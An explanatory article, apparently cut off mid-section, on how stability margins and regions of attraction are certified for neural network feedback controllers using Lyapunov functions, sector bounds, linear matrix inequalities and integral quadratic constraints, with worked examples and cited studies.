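# Stability margins of neural network controllers: how they are computed from Lyapunov functions and how they compare with output range analysis

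## What is a stability margin when the controller is a neural network?

A stability margin is the amount by which a controlled system can differ from the model its designers used and still be stable. Designers need one because no model is exact. The real machine may be a little heavier than the model, for example, or its motors may respond a little late. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, describe margins as "safety factors" against this mismatch, and aviation regulators include them in their rules. A neural network controller doesn't come with a known margin. An engineer can train one to balance a pendulum or keep a car in its lane, but the usual training methods don't guarantee anything about how the network and the machine behave together. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, give this as a reason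 why safety-critical industries have made little use of these controllers.

Even a small mismatch between the training model and the controlled system can affect performance. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on a simplified linear model of a pendulum on a cart. In simulation on a fuller physical model, the network still kept the pendulum upright, but the cart moved past its 0.2-metre limit. A somewhat larger mismatch might have made the pendulum fall. A stability margin measures how large the mismatch can be before that might happen.

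There are two families of methods for trying to prove that a network can handle its operating conditions. Lyapunov methods analyze the network and the machine together, using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system settles. Output range analysis starts from the network alone and computes bounds on its outputs for a given set of inputs.

### A loop small enough to check by hand

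Control engineers call the machine the plant. The controller reads the plant's state and sends a command, the plant moves, and the controller reads the new state. Since each acts on the other, the two form a closed loop. About the smallest closed loop with a neural network in it has one state and one neuron:

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), with u(k) = −0.7 tanh(x(k))

Here k counts time steps, x is the state (such as a pendulum's tilt) and u is the command. Tanh is a common choice for the nonlinear part of a neuron. It nearly equals its input when the input is small and flattens out at plus or minus 1 when the input is large.

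Without the controller, the state grows by 20 percent per step and doubles in about four steps. With the controller, a state that starts at x = 1 shrinks to 0.67, 0.39 and 0.21 over the next three steps. A state that starts at x = 4 grows to 4.10, 4.22 and 4.37, because the neuron's output has already leveled off while the plant's growth per step keeps increasing with x.

An equilibrium is a state at which the loop stays if nothing disturbs it. The equilibria of this loop are the solutions of 0.2x = 0.7 tanh(x), which are zero and about ±3.49. An equilibrium is stable if the state stays within any chosen distance of it, provided that it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it over time. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium.

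The standard tool for proving any of this without simulating every starting state is a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. For the one-neuron loop, V = x² works. When x is between 0 and 3.49, 0.7 tanh(x) is larger than 0.2x, so the next state is smaller than x. Since tanh(x) is also smaller than x, the next state is larger than 0.5x and stays positive. V therefore decreases at every step, and by symmetry the same holds for x between −3.49 and 0. Beyond 3.49 the first inequality reverses and the state grows forever. So the region of attraction is exactly the interval between the two outer equilibria.

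The proof needs a level set, the set of all states with V below some value c, that lies entirely within the region where V decreases. A trajectory cannot leave such a set, because V would have to increase. Without one, a trajectory could leave the region while V is still falling, and V might not decrease outside it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) defines a certified region of attraction in this way. Because time there advances in steps, its proof also accounts for where a single step can take a state from the checked region. In the one-neuron loop, the level set is x² < 12.2, which happens to cover the whole region of attraction, though this generally can't be expected with more than one state.

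### Gain margin and phase margin

The classical stability margins are defined for linear loops, in which doubling the input doubles the output. When a linear plant receives a sine wave, it outputs a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled by a factor called the gain and shifted in time by an amount called the phase, which is measured in degrees of a full cycle. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's gain can be multiplied while the loop remains stable, and the phase margin is the largest phase shift that can be added before it becomes unstable.

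Seiler and colleagues work through an example with the plant 1/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) and a controller that simply multiplies by 25. In this notation each power of s stands for one differentiation with respect to time. If the plant's true gain is g times what the model has, the behaviour of the closed loop depends on the roots of

s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10 + 25g = 0

and the loop is stable as long as every root has a negative real part. At the border of instability a root sits at s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency of an oscillation that neither grows nor dies out. Putting jω into the equation and separating real from imaginary parts gives ω³ = 10ω, so ω is 3.16 radians per second, and 10ω² = 10 + 25g, so g is 3.6. The gain can rise 3.6-fold before the loop starts to oscillate. It can also drop all the way to zero, since this plant is stable on its own.

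The phase margin of the same loop is 29.1 degrees, at a frequency of 1.78 radians per second. Any delay in the loop shifts the phase, and computers in the loop cause delays. At that frequency, a shift of 29.1 degrees corresponds to a delay of about 0.29 seconds. The gain and phase margins each let only one of the two quantities differ from the model, while the disk margin lets both vary together.

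### Why the classical margins do not carry over

A linear loop that returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance also returns after a large one, because its response scales in proportion to the disturbance. One gain margin therefore applies to every state, however far from equilibrium.

A neural network has no single gain to which a margin could apply. The one-neuron controller's gain, meaning the size of its output divided by its input, is 0.70 near zero, 0.53 at x = 1, 0.34 at x = 2 and 0.20 at x = 3.49. Cancelling the plant's own growth takes a gain of at least 0.20, so the region of attraction ends at x = 3.49. A controller built from ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, consists of affine pieces (linear functions with offsets), as in the pendulum controller of *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, and its gain can jump from one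 piece to the next.

The obvious remedy is to replace the network with its linear approximation at the equilibrium and analyse the resulting linear loop. This is Lyapunov's indirect method, which Markolf and Stursberg adapted to neural controllers in *Stability Analysis for State Feedback Control Systems Established as Neural Networks* (2021). In one test case, a network with 30 hidden neurons controlled a plant with two states. Training had left the equilibrium slightly off the origin, so they first corrected the output neuron's bias from 1.5865 to 1.5860. They then differentiated the network at the origin, layer by layer, and computed the eigenvalues of the linearised loop, whose real parts determine how fast each component of a small disturbance grows or decays. Both real parts were about −1.14. Because they are negative, disturbances decay and the origin is asymptotically stable.

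In discrete time the test is that the eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. The one-neuron loop has a single eigenvalue, 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so it passes. Some papers call the remaining distance to 1 the "stability margin". *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) does so for a ReLU controller with two gains, taking the smaller of the two distances. By that definition the one-neuron loop has a margin of 0.5 at the origin. This margin measures how quickly small disturbances shrink, and converting it into a tolerable delay or gain error takes further work.

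The indirect method does not show how far from the equilibrium stability holds. Suppose an actuator fault scales the one-neuron controller's output by a factor g. The linearised loop is stable as long as 1.2 − 0.7g lies between −1 and 1, that is, for g between 0.29 and 3.14. At g = 0.3 the loop is just inside its gain margin, and the origin is still stable, but the outer equilibria have moved in from 3.49 to 0.39. A disturbance that pushes the state to 0.5 now makes it diverge, whereas without the fault it would have returned to the origin. The linear margin is therefore nearly useless where disturbances of that size are expected, even though it is correct about the origin.

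A real case of this kind comes from a conventional flight controller. The US Navy lost several F/A-18 aircraft to the "falling leaf", an out-of-control oscillation in roll and yaw, before a revised control law suppressed it. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas compared the old and new laws in *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques to the F/A-18*. In the rudder channel, both had a gain margin of 34 decibels, with phase margins of 77 and 76 degrees. When gain and phase could vary in all channels at once during a steady turn, both laws tolerated about 12.5 decibels and 64 degrees. Nobody could have told from these margins which law had lost aircraft. In a later draft, *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, they report that more advanced linear tests noticeably favoured the revised law, but they find such results hard to interpret because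 the motion is thoroughly nonlinear.

Linearisation is still useful close to the equilibrium, where other checks tend to fail. Markolf and Stursberg used interval arithmetic, which computes with guaranteed ranges instead of single numbers, to find where their Lyapunov function decreases, and found that this check could fail in a tiny neighbourhood of the origin. For a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of the linearisation for states in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and a formal solver to check the Lyapunov conditions further out.

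### Four things that can change

A margin is always a margin against some particular change, and for a neural controller there are four places where the change can occur.

| What changes | Example | What the margin is measured in |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's dynamics | a delay, or a vibration missing from the model | a gain factor or decibels, degrees of phase, seconds of delay |
| The plant's parameters | mass, friction, an aerodynamic coefficient | percent, or multiples of an assumed range |
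| The starting state | a gust that tilts the aircraft | the size of the region from which the loop returns |
| The controller itself | an error in the network's output, or rounded weights | the largest output error, or the largest change in the weights |

The F/A-18 comparison has figures for several of these. Chakraborty and colleagues let eight aerodynamic terms vary by 10 percent either way and computed the factor by which that range could grow before the linearised loop became unstable. In steady turns the factor was 8.7 for the old control law and 10.8 for the new one. They also computed the size of an ellipsoid of safe starting states, which they call a kind of "nonlinear stability margin", and warn that it is not comparable with the linear one. Margins for other kinds of change, such as seconds of delay and degrees of tilt, can't be converted into each other either, so a claim that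 one controller has "more margin" than another means little unless we know which change the margin measures.

The changes also interact. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) defines a robust region of attraction as the set of starting states from which the loop returns under every plant perturbation in a given set. If that set of perturbations grows, the region can only shrink or stay the same. In the faulty actuator example above, allowing a gain as low as 0.3 shrinks the one-neuron loop's region by almost nine tenths.

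Errors in the controller can move the equilibrium as well as destabilise it. In Markolf and Stursberg's network, a bias error of 0.0005 was enough to shift the equilibrium away from the target. Such a loop may still be stable around the wrong state, so a margin against weight errors has to specify whether ending up close to the target is good enough.

### The certified margin and the true one

The true margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that destabilises the loop. For the one-neuron loop, we can calculate it with a few lines of algebra. For a network with hundreds of neurons and a plant with several states, engineers can usually get only a certified margin, a perturbation size up to which they can prove the loop stays stable. The certified margin is a lower bound on the true margin, which may be much larger.

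Upper bounds come from failures. One trajectory that diverges proves that the true margin is no larger than the disturbance that started it. Chakraborty and colleagues worked on the F/A-18 from both sides, looking for the largest ellipsoid of starting states from which the aircraft returns to its turn. Lyapunov functions certified a level of 0.0124 for the old control law and 0.0253 for the new one. Up to two million random simulations for each law turned up diverging trajectories at 0.0156 and 0.0295. The levels are squared sizes. For a disturbance in sideslip alone, the certified ones correspond to 6.4 and 9.1 degrees. What settles the comparison is that the old law's upper bound lies below the new law's lower bound, so the new law has the larger safe ellipsoid wherever in those gaps the true values are. (All this holds for the simplified polynomial models that they fitted to the aircraft,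 which is a real limitation.)

A small certified margin, however, can be largely the result of a weak proof rather than a fragile loop. For the same aircraft under the old law, the Lyapunov function that comes straight from linearisation certified a margin of only 0.00008, about 150 times smaller than the better function did. The iron-ball controller in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* is a milder example. Its Lyapunov function decreases well outside the largest level set that the proof could use, which suggests that the true region of attraction is larger than the certified one.

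One bad simulation run can refute a claimed margin, but no number of good runs can prove it, because the claim covers infinitely many starting states and perturbations. A run may also end before an instability becomes visible. If the one-neuron loop starts at 3.50, just outside its region of attraction, the state reaches only 3.53 after ten steps, so the loop would appear to be at rest. The failures that matter may also be rare. The F/A-18's original validation, which included simulations, did not detect the falling leaf. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a nonlinear simulation model can reproduce it, but the run has to start from the right state.

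Sampling can do better than plain simulation if it tests the Lyapunov conditions directly. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, search a region for the point where V comes closest to increasing, then use extreme value statistics to estimate how bad the worst point could be. They ran this on a system with 500 states, and they put the usual limit for deterministic proofs at about 20. A single point where V increases is enough to reject the proposed region, while accepting it takes the full sampling budget. The result then has a nominal confidence of 99.99 percent, provided the samples explored the region well enough, which the method cannot verify. A rejection does not show that the loop fails, as a diverging trajectory would, because another function might still certify the same region.

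## How can one Lyapunov function cover a whole network?

For the one-neuron loop, two inequalities about tanh were enough to prove that V = x² decreases. Networks that control real machines have dozens or hundreds of neurons, and later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as inputs, so nobody can do the same proof by inspection. Yin and colleagues replace every neuron with a simple inequality that its input and output always satisfy. A computer then searches for a Lyapunov function that decreases for every combination of inputs and outputs that the inequalities allow.

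The Lyapunov function itself stays small. A feed-forward network, in which signals pass from layer to layer and never back, keeps no memory between time steps, so V only has to depend on the plant's state. For a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, it has the form

V = p1 θ² + 2 p2 θω + p3 ω²

with three numbers to find, however many neurons the controller has. In matrix notation this is V(x) = x'Px, where P is a symmetric matrix that holds the three numbers and x' is the state written as a row. P has to be positive definite, meaning that V is positive for every state except zero. The level sets of V are then ellipses, or ellipsoids if there are more than two states.

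### Separating the neurons from the weights

Most of what a network computes is linear. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds offsets called biases. Only then does it apply an activation function, such as tanh, to each result. Yin and colleagues collect the inputs of all the activation functions in one long vector v and their outputs in another vector w. The network then splits into two equations:

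(u, v) = N (x, w, 1)

w = φ(v)

The matrix N contains the weights and biases, and φ applies the activation function to each entry of v. In the one-neuron controller, v = x, w = tanh(v) and u = −0.7w. In a network with two layers of 32 neurons, v and w have 64 entries each. The first 32 entries of v depend only on the state, and the other 32 depend on the first layer's outputs.

The rearranged network is still the same controller. Its only nonlinear part is now 64 copies of tanh, each with one input and one output, and a function that simple is easy to bound.

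Biases can move the equilibrium away from zero. The method passes the equilibrium state through the network once, records every neuron's input and output, and measures all later signals as differences from those values, so the biases cancel. From here on, the equilibrium is taken to be zero unless stated otherwise, which keeps the formulas short.

### Replacing tanh with two lines

A function lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. As a formula, with w as the function's output for the input v:

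(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

The two factors have the same sign exactly when w is between αv and βv. Tanh and ReLU lie in the sector [0, 1] for every input, so this sector bound is global. An inequality like this one, which is quadratic in a block's input and output, is called a quadratic constraint.

The drawback is that many other functions satisfy the same inequality. The sector [0, 1] includes a neuron that outputs half its input, one that always outputs zero, and one that switches between the two from step to step. A proof that relies only on the sector bound has to hold for all of them.

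### Adding the constraints to the decrease condition

We want V to fall at every step for which the sector bounds hold. Yin and colleagues multiply each neuron's sector expression by a nonnegative number λ, add the results to the change in V, and require the total to be negative:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

This has to hold for every x and w (other than both being zero), including values of w that the network would never output. If it does, the change in V is negative for the actual network, because every term in the sum is zero or positive there. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure and the numbers λ multipliers. The computer can choose each multiplier, which sets how strongly the proof relies on one neuron's bound.

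This requirement is much easier to check than the original one, even though it covers more values of w. The next state, the command and the neuron inputs are all linear in x and w. The left side is therefore quadratic in x and w, and it is negative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix is negative definite. The entries of that matrix depend linearly on the unknowns, P and the multipliers, so the requirement is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. Finding unknowns that satisfy it is a semidefinite program, which is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a poor local solution. For a linear plant with two states and a controller with 64 neurons, the matrix has 66 rows, and the unknowns are three entries of P and 64 multipliers.

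If V decreases wherever a single quadratic constraint holds, the S-procedure can always prove it with some multiplier. With several constraints, V may decrease wherever they all hold even though no set of multipliers proves it. So for any network with more than one neuron, the LMI is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary.

### Why the global sector proves nothing for an unstable plant

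In the one-neuron loop the next state is 1.2x − 0.7w. With V = x², the change in V is

0.44x² − 1.68xw + 0.49w²

and the global sector lets us add λw(x − w). Now set w to zero. The added term vanishes whatever λ is, and 0.44x² remains, which is positive. No multiplier can repair this. The sector [0, 1] includes a slope of zero, and a neuron with that slope never sends a command. The proof would have to cover the uncontrolled plant, which is unstable.

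Bigger networks have the same problem. If every entry of w is zero, the command is zero and all the sector terms vanish, so V would have to decrease for the plant alone. So with the global sector, the LMI can have a solution only if the plant is stable without its controller. This excludes an upright pendulum and many of the other machines for which a stability proof matters most.

### Tightening the sector on an interval

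The slope from the origin to a point on the tanh curve gets close to zero only for large inputs. If a neuron's input stays between −v̄ and v̄, the curve lies between the lines through the origin with slopes tanh(v̄)/v̄ and 1. With v̄ = 1, that gives the sector [0.76, 1], which no longer includes the dead neuron. This is called a local sector bound because it holds only on that interval.

Every neuron needs such an interval. Yin and colleagues choose the intervals for the first layer and compute the rest by interval bound propagation. Suppose the first layer has two tanh neurons with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. Their outputs then lie between −0.0997 and 0.0997. If a neuron in the second layer has weights 3 and −2, its input is three times the first output minus twice the second. This input is largest when the first output is at its maximum and the second at its minimum, which gives 5 × 0.0997,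 or about 0.50. By symmetry the smallest input is about −0.50, so the local sector for this neuron is [0.92, 1]. The same calculation gives the intervals for each later layer.

These intervals always contain the true range, but they can be much too wide, because the calculation treats the neurons in a layer as if they could vary independently. If the two first-layer neurons in the example received the same input, they would both output the same value w, and the second-layer input would be 3w − 2w = w. Its true range would be −0.0997 to 0.0997, a fifth as wide as the interval the propagation gives. The overestimate can build up from layer to layer, so the later layers often get the loosest sectors. However, the technique takes little computation, and *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) still applies it to tanh controllers for reaction-diffusion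 equations, which describe how something like heat or a chemical spreads and reacts.

ReLU neurons benefit less. If a ReLU neuron's equilibrium input is zero, its slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so its sector is [0, 1] on any interval around zero, however narrow. In a ReLU network without biases, every neuron has an equilibrium input of zero, and sector bounds alone can't certify the network for an unstable plant. Biases can help by moving the equilibrium input away from zero. If that input is 1 and the interval runs from −1 to 3, the line from the equilibrium point to the left end of the curve has slope 0.5, so the sector measured from the equilibrium is [0.5, 1].

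*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) uses a related constraint that bounds the slope between any two points on the interval. For a ReLU neuron, this bound is tighter than [0, 1] only if the neuron stays on or stays off throughout the interval.

### Keeping the state where the local sectors hold

So far the argument is circular. The local sectors hold only while the first layer's inputs stay within their bounds. Whether they do depends on where the state goes, which is what we wanted to use the sectors to prove.

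Yin and colleagues break the circle with a second condition. Let Wᵢ be the row of weights that turns the state into the input of first-layer neuron i, and let v̄ᵢ be the bound they assumed for that input. For each neuron in the first layer they require

Wᵢ P⁻¹ Wᵢ' ≤ v̄ᵢ²

The left side is the square of the largest input that the neuron can receive from any state in the ellipsoid x'Px ≤ 1. The condition therefore keeps the whole ellipsoid inside the region where the first layer's inputs stay within their bounds, and interval propagation then bounds the inputs to the later layers. The inverse of P makes the formula nonlinear, but an equivalent matrix inequality is linear in P, so the solver can impose both conditions together.

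With both conditions in place, the proof goes one time step at a time:

1. The state starts in the ellipsoid, so the first layer's inputs are within their bounds and all the local sectors hold at this step.
2. Because the sectors hold, the first LMI gives a lower V at the next step.
3. V was at most 1 and has fallen, so the next state is in the ellipsoid too, and the argument starts again from there.

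The proof isn't circular, because at each step it establishes that the state is inside the ellipsoid before using the sectors. The first LMI bounds V at the next state using only the sectors at the current one, so even a large step can't take the state outside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is therefore an invariant set, meaning that a state that starts inside it stays inside. At every step, V also falls by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from the equilibrium, so the state converges to it, and every state in the ellipsoid belongs to the region of attraction.

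The first LMI restricts the shape of the ellipsoid but not its size, because it still holds if P and all the multipliers are multiplied by the same positive number. The second condition limits the size. Among all solutions, Yin and colleagues pick the one with the smallest trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries), because a smaller P means a larger ellipsoid. This choice depends on the units, so measuring the angle in degrees instead of radians could produce a different ellipsoid for the same pendulum.

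### The one-neuron loop again

With the local sector [α, 1], the expression that has to be negative for the one-neuron loop is

0.44x² − 1.68xw + 0.49w² + λ(w − αx)(x − w)

Take α = 2/7 and λ = 1.96. The expression then simplifies to

−3(0.2x − 0.7w)²

which is never positive. It is zero only when w = 2x/7, and in that case the next state is 1.2x − 0.2x, the same as the current one. For any α above 2/7 the same multiplier makes the expression strictly negative. Below 2/7 no multiplier works, because setting w = αx removes the added term and leaves a V that increases. The effective slope of the neuron, w/x, must therefore exceed 2/7 on the whole interval.

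For tanh this slope is tanh(x)/x, which stays above 2/7 as long as |x| is below about 3.49. The only weight in the first layer is 1, so if V = px², the second condition requires p to be at least 1/v̄². The smallest allowed p gives the set of all states with |x| ≤ v̄. By choosing v̄ just below 3.49, we certify every starting state with |x| below about 3.49.

| Assumed bound on \|x\| | Local sector of tanh | Worst growth factor per step in that sector | Certified starting states |
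|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.997, 1] | 0.50 | \|x\| ≤ 0.1 |
| 1 | [0.762, 1] | 0.67 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| 2 | [0.482, 1] | 0.86 | \|x\| ≤ 2 |
| 3 | [0.332, 1] | 0.97 | \|x\| ≤ 3 |
| 3.49 | [0.286, 1] | just under 1 | \|x\| ≤ 3.49 |
| 4 | [0.250, 1] | 1.03 | none |

This is the exact region of attraction, which the method finds partly by luck. The S-procedure is exact because there is only one constraint. The region is an interval centred on zero, which a one-dimensional ellipsoid can match exactly. The loosest line of the sector also touches the tanh curve at the ends of this interval, where the loop has its outer equilibria. A network with two layers and a plant with two states will usually have none of these advantages.

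### How wide the interval should be

With a bound of 4 (the table's last row), the assumed interval is too wide and the method certifies no states, not even those close to zero. One sector has to describe the neuron on the whole interval, so the flat part of the curve at x = 4 makes the sector too loose everywhere.

An interval that is too narrow still gives a valid guarantee, but over a smaller region than necessary. It makes the sectors very tight and the LMI easier to satisfy, but the second condition then keeps the ellipsoid small. Yin and colleagues suggest giving all first-layer neurons the same bound, trying a grid of values up to the largest one for which the LMIs still have a solution, and keeping the value that gives the largest ellipsoid. In the one-neuron loop, the best value is the largest one for which the LMIs have a solution. With several states it may be smaller, because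 close to that limit few matrices P satisfy the first LMI, and their ellipsoids may be long and thin.

Hashemi and colleagues face the same circularity and handle it a little differently. They assume that the state lies in a box, with every state variable between −ε and ε, and use bisection to find the largest ε for which their LMI has a solution. Bisection works because any solution for a large box is also a solution for a smaller one, where the sectors are at least as tight. They then enlarge the ellipsoid until it touches the sides of the box. Because they have already fixed P, the ellipsoid may fill the box poorly, which is a disadvantage compared with solving for shape and size together.

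Their example is an unstable plant with two states. The controller has two layers of 32 ReLU neurons, and they trained it on 6,284 states to imitate model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. The largest box had ε = 0.669. This is far below the limit of 5 that the original controller allowed for each state, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because, with commands limited to the range from −1 to 1, no controller could bring this plant's second state back from beyond 2.5.

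### The inverted pendulum

Yin and colleagues tested their method on an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor limited to 0.7 newton-metres of torque. The controller has two layers of 32 tanh neurons and sends a command every 0.02 seconds. They trained it with policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. During training, they sampled each command from a bell curve centred on the network's output, and afterwards they used the output itself as the command. They kept all biases at zero to make the upright position an equilibrium.

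The method as described so far requires a linear plant, but the pendulum is nonlinear because gravity acts in proportion to sin θ and the motor cannot exceed its torque limit. Yin and colleagues treat both nonlinearities as additional blocks with sector bounds. This requires a more general version of the theorem, which also covers uncertain dynamics. They write sin θ as θ minus a remainder, which lies between 0 and 0.087θ if the angle stays within 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees) of upright. For the motor, they use interval propagation to find the largest command the network could send. The lower slope of the motor's sector is the torque limit, 0.7, divided by that command.

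The bound on the first layer's inputs is set to 0.1. Within that bound tanh is almost a straight line, with a sector of [0.997, 1], so the first layer adds very little looseness to the proof. Most of the looseness must come from the second layer, the motor limit and the gravity term.

The result is an ellipse in the plane of angle and angular velocity, and the pendulum provably returns to upright from every state inside it. The proof requires the ellipse to lie within both assumed limits, so it covers no angle beyond 42 degrees. The torque from gravity, which can reach 0.74 newton-metres on this pendulum, exceeds what the motor can deliver once the tilt passes about 72 degrees, so a pendulum at rest beyond that angle will fall whatever the controller does. The proof doesn't establish whether the controller can recover from angles between 42 and 72 degrees.

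Setting the biases to zero restricts training. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) avoids this restriction for a pendulum with the same mass, length and friction. It adds an integrator to the loop, which accumulates the remaining error until the error disappears, so the network's biases no longer determine where the pendulum settles. Its network imitates a model predictive controller, and the bound on the first layer's inputs is 0.345. This is over three times the value in the other experiment, but the two networks have different weights, so the region isn't necessarily three times as large.

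The proof also applies to a model that advances in time steps, whereas a real pendulum moves continuously. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, work in continuous time and keep the plant's nonlinear terms as they are. They search for a polynomial V of higher degree and prove that expressions have the required sign by writing them as sums of squares. One of their examples is a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches, with a controller of four ReLU neurons. A polynomial of degree four proved that the loop is stable from every starting state. When they used a linearised model and a sector bound for the spring's cubic term, they could verify stability only for starting states inside a circle of radius 0.2. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the proof treats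 the plant. However, this plant is stable even without its controller, and their discrete-time version of the problem was already too large to solve.

### When the LMI has no solution

If the solver finds no solution, the loop may still be stable. In the one-neuron loop with an assumed bound of 4, the LMI has no solution because the sector contains the linear controller u = −0.175x, which would make the state grow by 2.5 percent per step. The actual neuron matches this controller only at |x| = 4, and its gain is much higher closer to zero.

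This may be typical of linear plants. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) cites a recent result that, for linear plants, a failed LMI implies that some nonlinearity in the considered class destabilises the loop. The failure therefore reflects a real instability, though perhaps with a different controller from the one in use. An engineer can respond by narrowing the interval or by adding constraints that fit the activation functions more closely, which excludes some controllers whose behaviour the network could never reproduce.

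The other obstacle is the network's size, because every neuron adds a row to the matrix and a multiplier to the unknowns. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, describe LMIs of this kind as computationally demanding for networks with many neurons and prone to numerical problems. They also call the resulting estimates of the region of attraction generally conservative. Removing unimportant neurons before the analysis reduces the computation, as *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* suggests, but the certificate then applies to the smaller network, so the machine has to run that network.

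## How are delays, actuator errors and uncertain parameters included in the proof?

The LMI for a network controller uses an exact model of the plant, so it gives no margin against a late message, a lagging steering motor or a spring stiffer than its rating. To account for these mismatches, Yin and colleagues replace the unknown part of the plant with an inequality, much as they do for neurons.

The plant then consists of a known linear part and an unknown block Δ. The known part sends a signal p into the block, and the block returns a signal q. For a faulty actuator, p is the command and q is the difference between the actuator's output and the command. When Δ is zero, the plant matches its model.

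### Inequalities that hold over time

A neuron's sector bound holds at every step because the neuron has no memory, but most unknown blocks have memory, and such a bound can fail for them. Suppose an actuator adds an error equal to a tenth of the previous command. If the command is 1 and then 0, the error is 0 and then 0.1. At the second step the error is nonzero while the command is zero, so no bound proportional to the current command can hold at every step. However, the sum of the squared errors from the start up to any step is at most a hundredth of the sum of the squared commands over the same steps.

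For a block that starts at rest and amplifies signals by a factor of at most δ, the inequality is

Σ (δ² p(k)² − q(k)²) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to N, for every N

Engineers call this a norm-bounded block. Its inequality is the simplest integral quadratic constraint, or IQC. In the general form, p and q first pass through a filter Ψ, a small linear system whose state ψ starts at zero. The filter's output is r, and the constraint requires the sum of r'Mr to be nonnegative for some matrix M. With a filter, an engineer can allow, for example, an error of 2 percent in slow commands and 50 percent in fast ones, which matches real actuator errors more closely.

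The IQC must hold for every N because the stability proof has to keep the state inside a region at each step. An IQC that holds on every finite horizon is "hard", and one that holds only for the infinite sum is "soft". Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, warn that the distinction depends both on the block and on how the frequency-domain constraint is split into a filter and a matrix. The same constraint can be split in several ways, and a given split may not produce a hard IQC.

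A delay of a known number of steps needs no IQC, since the model can simply store the old commands as extra states. If the delay is unknown, or varies between zero and d steps, we can write the late signal as the current one plus an error q(k) = p(k − d) − p(k). This error is a sum of at most d one-step changes in p. It follows that

Σ q(k)² ≤ d² Σ (p(k) − p(k − 1))²

again over every finite horizon, if p was zero before the start. The filter here is just a memory of the previous p. Using the plain norm bound for a delay would be hopeless with an unstable plant. An actuator that delivers nothing has an error as large as the command, and a delayed signal can also differ from the command by at least that much, so the proof would have to cover the dead actuator too. The filtered version excludes it, because a slowly changing command must arrive almost intact.

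The one-neuron loop can be checked by hand near zero, where tanh(x) is approximately x and the model is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + q(k). An error q changes the command from one step to the next by at most 1.4/1.5 = 0.93 times the size of q, and the change is largest for the fastest oscillation. A delay of up to one step feeds at most this change back as a new error, so errors die out and the loop is stable. For a delay of up to two steps, the factor doubles to 1.87 and the test fails. The loop is in fact unstable with a constant two-step delay, because small oscillations grow by about 6 percent per step.

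### Using the slope of the activation function

The same tools sharpen the description of the network. To exclude neurons that change their output while the input stays the same, which the sector bound allows, Yin and colleagues add the "off-by-one" IQC, which links each neuron's input and output at one step to those at the step before. If the slope of the activation function lies between m and L, then

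Σ [(L v(k) − w(k)) − (L v(k−1) − w(k−1))] · (w(k) − m v(k)) ≥ 0

where v is the neuron's input, w is its output, and both are zero before the start. Individual terms can be negative, but each is at least as large as the change in a stored quantity that starts at zero and never goes below it. The changes add up to the final value of that quantity, so the sum can't be negative.

For slopes between 0 and 1, the constraint excludes, for example, a neuron whose input stays at 1 while its output alternates between 1 and 0. Its outputs satisfy the sector [0, 1] at every step, but the terms of the sum are 0, 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on, so the constraint fails at the third step.

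The slope of tanh on the interval from −v̄ to v̄ lies between 1 − tanh²(v̄) and 1. Slope bounds can also describe nonlinearities in the plant. In the pendulum experiment, Yin and colleagues described the remaining gravity term, θ − sin θ, with a sector bound and an off-by-one integral quadratic constraint (IQC) based on its slope, which lies between 0 and 0.2548.

The drawback is that the filters add one state per neuron. For a plant with four states, the matrix P has ten numbers. With 64 neurons and an off-by-one filter on each, the extended system has 68 states and P has 2,346 numbers.

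### The enlarged proof

A filter's output depends on past inputs, so the plant's state alone no longer determines what happens next. Theorem 2 of Yin and colleagues therefore uses an extended state ζ, which stacks the plant's state x on the filter's state ψ, and a Lyapunov function V = ζ'Pζ. The filter is used only in the proof and doesn't have to be built into the controller.

The condition is the earlier one with one more term:

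V(ζ(k+1)) − V(ζ(k)) + r(k)'M r(k) + Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

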